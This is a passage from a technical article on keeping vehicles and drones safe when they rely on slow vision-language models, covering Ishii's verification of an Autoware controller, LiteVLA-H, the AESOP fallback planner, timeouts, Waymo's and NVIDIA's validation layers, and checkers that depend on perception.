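*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, October 2026) examined that kind of controller in Autoware, an open-source driving platform that researchers and companies use in real vehicles. The controller receives a planned path as a list of waypoints and calculates steering and acceleration.

A full description of the controller contains trigonometric functions that make proofs difficult, so Ishii proved properties of a simpler model. It places the target waypoint x metres ahead of the car and y metres to its left. The arc from the car to the waypoint has curvature

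k = 2y/(x² + y²).

For a waypoint 10 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left, k is about 0.02 per metre, or a turn radius of about 50 metres. The model allows any steering and acceleration values that keep the waypoint within a margin ε of the arc and leave enough distance to reach the target speed, so one proof can cover many controllers.

Ishii proved two properties with KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for systems that combine software with continuous motion. The safety property is that the car always stays within the margin around the arc and its speed is in the target range whenever it comes within ε of the waypoint. The liveness property is that, while the car is moving and the waypoint lies ahead, some sequence of commands brings it to the waypoint at the right speed.

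These proofs apply to Autoware only while its behaviour meets the model's conditions. To measure how often it does, Ishii ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, in two simulators, and checked the recordings afterwards. The script divided the recordings into roughly 2,000 to 2,800 stretches per simulator, each with one target waypoint. The table gives the results for margins of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s.

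| Outcome | Simple simulator | AWSIM, with a physics engine |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions not met | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| All conditions met, waypoint reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| All conditions met, waypoint missed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Later condition broken, waypoint reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Later condition broken, waypoint missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

For every margin Ishii tried, the car reached its waypoint whenever Autoware met all the conditions. This result is empirical, because the liveness proof shows only that suitable commands exist, and Autoware might not choose them. At least one condition failed in about 16% of the stretches in the simple simulator and 23% in AWSIM, so the proofs do not cover those stretches in full. These figures exclude 7 tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM that produced no recordings because planning or control failed.

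The model also treats the car as a bicycle whose wheels never slip. Ishii tested one of Autoware's two steering methods, at mostly default settings, and left collision avoidance to future work. Running the monitor during a drive, which Ishii considers feasible, is also future work.

The largest gap in the verification for a fallback controller is probably the braking limit. Ishii's conditions allow acceleration and braking of up to 1.5 m/s², which is enough for the controller's normal limit of 1 m/s², but an emergency stop at 6 m/s² would violate them. The verification therefore covers ordinary path following, and a fallback controller would need a separate proof for hard braking, when tyres are also most likely to slip.

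### One model at two speeds

A fallback keeps the car safe when a large model is slow, but it doesn't use what the model can contribute. Two-speed designs try to do both. In DriveVLM-Dual, a 2024 system from Tsinghua University and the carmaker Li Auto, a VLM occasionally proposes a coarse trajectory and a conventional planner refines it at a higher rate. *A Hierarchical Test Platform for Vision Language Model (VLM)-Integrated Real-World Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a test car with a similar division, in which a VLM gives high-level instructions and ordinary driving software handles the detailed motion.

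*LiteVLA-H* (Williams, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model for both speeds. The 256-million-parameter model runs on a drone's onboard computer, a Jetson AGX Orin. In its fast mode, it outputs one token, which is a movement command for the drone. In its slow mode, it describes the scene and any hazards. Meanwhile, a conventional flight controller keeps the drone stable.

| Output | Time | Rate if run continuously |
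|---|---|---|
| One action token | 50.65 ms | 19.74 per second |
| One sentence | 149.90 ms | 6.67 per second |
| Two sentences and an action cue | 153.53 ms | 6.51 per second |
| Three sentences and an action cue | 164.57 ms | 6.08 per second |

Prefill takes 47.8 ms, or 94% of the time needed to produce an action, so a shorter output would save almost no time. An action is always a single token, so the time does not depend on how much text the model would need to describe the scene.

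The scheduler gives actions priority by requesting a sentence at most once every three action cycles and delaying or skipping it if an action is due. Williams and colleagues report that the drone keeps its full rate of 19.74 actions per second while producing 6.67 sentences per second. But 19.74 actions at 50.65 ms each take a full second of computing, and so do 6.67 sentences at 149.90 ms each. The drone could reach both rates at once only if the two modes overlapped on one processor without slowing each other down, which the experiments on shared GPUs make hard to believe. The reported rates are more likely what each mode can reach when it runs alone.

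The times also exclude the camera, the flight controller and the motors, which Williams and colleagues say a flight-safety case would have to measure separately. The measured 51 ms is good for a small onboard model, but it is not a bound, and the scheduler does not guarantee that a warning in a sentence will arrive before the drone reaches the hazard.

### Keeping the fallbacks open

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system whose planner accounts for the language model's delay. (It is separate from the GPU-resident software of Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues.) A fast detector flags unusual situations, and a slow language model selects a response. While the language model runs, the planner keeps the possible responses feasible.

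Engineers first define recovery regions, such as an alternative landing site for a drone. Once the robot is in such a region, it must be able to stay there safely. They also store embeddings of ordinary scenes. During operation, AESOP repeats these steps:

1. The planner calculates a normal path and, for each available recovery region, a path that reaches it within T time steps.
2. All these paths share their first command, so carrying out that command never closes off every recovery. The recovery paths also share their first K commands, where K is the longest time the language model may take to answer.
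3. The detector compares the current scene with the stored ones. If nothing similar is in the collection, it raises an alarm and the program queries the language model.
4. While waiting, the robot keeps to commands that leave every listed recovery available. In practice it usually slows down.
5. If the language model judges the anomaly harmless, the robot resumes its task. If it selects a recovery region, the robot follows the path to that region and arrives no more than T + 1 steps after the alarm.

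Written out, the constraint that keeps the choices open is

u_i(k) = u_j(k) for all recovery paths i and j, and for every step k up to K,

where u is the command. The paths may separate only after the answer has arrived.

Sinha and colleagues compared AESOP with two other planners in 500 simulated drone flights, using K = 1.5 seconds and T = 4 seconds. AESOP, which allows for the delay in the language model's response, reached the recovery region the model chose in every flight. A planner that kept recovery paths available but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that looked for a path only after the response arrived succeeded in 15%.

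Their theorem guarantees that the robot can reach the chosen region, but the choice can still be wrong. In a text-based test with an air taxi, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. The theorem also doesn't cover anomalies that the detector misses, because the language model never receives a query about them.

### Replacing an unknown latency with a timeout

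The theorem assumes that the language model always answers within K. For their experiments with a real drone, Sinha and colleagues timed 500 queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo over the internet. The answers took 3.1 seconds on average, and 95% arrived within 4.3 seconds, which they used as K. No answer took longer than that during the flights, but one query in 20 can be expected to, and the guarantee does not cover those cases.

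A timeout removes the need for the assumption. If no answer arrives within K, the program ignores the language model and selects a default recovery. The wait is the smaller of K and the true latency, so the program never waits longer than K, even if the connection fails completely. Sinha and colleagues leave the choice of fallback after a timeout to future work, but their planner already has the necessary paths.

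The system pays for this bound by giving up some of the answers. With λ alarms an hour, a share h of them harmless, and a latency L, the expected number of needless stops an hour from timeouts is

λ·h·P(L > K).

If a car had ten harmless alarms an hour and 5% of the answers came too late, it would stop needlessly about once every two hours. Setting K at the 99th percentile would reduce this to once every ten hours, but the car would have to hold back longer after an alarm with a slow answer, and its planner would have to keep the recovery paths together longer on every trip.

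At driving speeds, a long K leaves little for the language model to decide. Suppose a car at 20 m/s detects an unusual obstacle 45 metres ahead and needs 0.2 seconds for sensing and actuation. It can stop in the remaining 41 metres by braking steadily at 4.9 m/s². It stops after 4.3 seconds, just as the timeout expires, so the model's answer by then can only determine whether the car sets off again. If the answer came within one second, the car would still be travelling at about 58 km/h and could release the brakes without much disruption.

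The timer and planner need timing guarantees too. On the drone's computer, solving the planning problem took an average of 0.023 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.019, but these figures don't bound the worst case. The theorem's proof shows that the rest of the previous plan is still valid one step later, so a program could follow the old plan when the solver is late, much as a car can follow a stored fail-safe trajectory. The old plan stays valid only if the vehicle moves as the model predicts.

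A default stop also has to be safe. A landed drone can stay where it is, but a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway is safe only if every driver behind it avoids it. A better default might be to slow down and move to the shoulder, but this takes longer and requires the system to detect whether the shoulder is clear.

### What Waymo and NVIDIA disclose

Companies that put large models in cars describe similar arrangements, though in much less detail. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes a foundation model with a fast part and a slow part. The fast part combines camera, lidar and radar data. The slow part is a VLM, trained using Google's Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, the VLM can signal that the car should take another route.

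Waymo distils its large driving models into smaller ones that run in the vehicle, and a separate onboard validation layer checks the trajectories they generate. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), Waymo explains that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and describes the validation layer as an independent, AI-based system that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws.

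This resembles Simplex, but differs in two ways that matter for a guarantee. The checker is based on AI, so it needs its own evidence of correctness, which Waymo has not published in these accounts. It is also unclear how independent the checker is, because in the 2025 description the foundation model's decoder both generates the trajectories and supplies signals for validating them. Waymo does not disclose a latency bound for either part or explain what the car does when the checker rejects a trajectory.

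Waymo has an unusually strong record on the road. It reports more than 200 million fully autonomous miles, and in the 2025 account it put its rate of crashes with serious injuries at less than a tenth of human drivers'. These measurements are evidence about the whole vehicle, including its validation layer, but they don't guarantee how it will behave.

NVIDIA's safety programme, Halos, covers hardware, software and inspection. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani, an NVIDIA executive, explains that the company's driving software runs an end-to-end AI stack in parallel with a classical safety stack, and that together they provide redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. The Mercedes-Benz CLA, which uses this software for driver assistance, was the best performer in the 2025 Euro NCAP crash-safety ratings. Those ratings assess the whole car, including its crash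 protection, so they provide little evidence of how the two stacks interact.

The analyst firm Constellation Research reports that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" as part of the system. According to TechDefused, a technology news site, this evaluator decides which stack is active, and engineers can fully trace how the classical stack reaches its decisions. If that is accurate, the evaluator is a Simplex switch. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* confirms that Halos pairs Alpamayo with independent safety checks, but does not explain how they work. An outsider assessing the design would need to know the recoverable region and the longest time a switch can take, and to see the evidence that the classical stack can always recover from wherever Alpamayo leaves the car.

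### Checkers that cannot see the obstacle

The main objection to all these designs is that the switch and the fallback, like rule-based monitors, still depend on perception. If the model and the checker receive the same wrong list of objects, the checker will approve the dangerous path, because its proof is valid for the listed objects and not for the actual street.

In AESOP's driving simulator tests, the anomaly detector worked from a list of objects produced by a vision network. The best version classified 70% of scenes correctly on average. When Sinha and colleagues corrected the list by hand, accuracy rose to 94%. The vision network had often described a real stop sign as "an image of a stop sign", which made it look the same to the detector as a picture of one on a billboard. Improving the detector could not have recovered the information the vision network had lost. The network was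 trained on real photographs, which probably made it worse at simulated scenes, so the gap may be smaller on the road.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that at least two independent sensing systems should be able to detect every object. They aim for fewer than 10⁻⁹ fatalities per hour and argue that about 10⁵ hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate the sensing. This is plausible because, by the 3/n rule, a system that went 10⁵ hours without a dangerous error would have an error rate below 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour at 95% confidence. If two such systems fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is below about 10⁻⁹.

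The calculation is very sensitive to shared causes of error. If just 1% of one system's errors also affect the other, the combined rate can reach 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about 300 times the target. Camera and lidar can both perform poorly in thick fog, and engineers may have trained both systems on data with the same omissions. To show that the shared rate is below the target, engineers would need to observe the two systems together for about three billion hours without a shared error, or have a strong physical argument that they do not fail together.

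Part of that argument rests on using different types of sensor. Waymo points out that radar can detect objects through heavy rain, fog and dust that obscure the cameras. But the software has to be independent too. In Waymo's foundation model, a single network combines camera, radar and lidar data, so an error in that network could affect everything that follows. A checker with its own radar or lidar processing would be better protected. It could also be simple, because it would only need to detect that something solid is in the way, without recognising it as a pedestrian.

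Such a checker will also stop the car more often. If either sensing system can trigger the brakes, the car misses a hazard only when both systems fail to detect it, but a false alarm from either one is enough to stop the car. Two systems that each raise a false alarm once in 100 hours would together raise one about every 50 hours. Requiring both to agree before braking would make false alarms rare, but the car would then not brake for a pedestrian that either system missed.

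Independent sensing answers the objection for collisions with solid objects, if engineers can support the claim that it is independent. It does not help with hazards that depend on meaning. When a police officer gives a hand signal or a vehicle is burning beside a clear lane, the road may be physically free, so a radar-based checker would not intervene. The car needs the VLM in those scenes, and a fallback can bound the harm from a late or missing answer only if the car slows down before the VLM has interpreted the scene.
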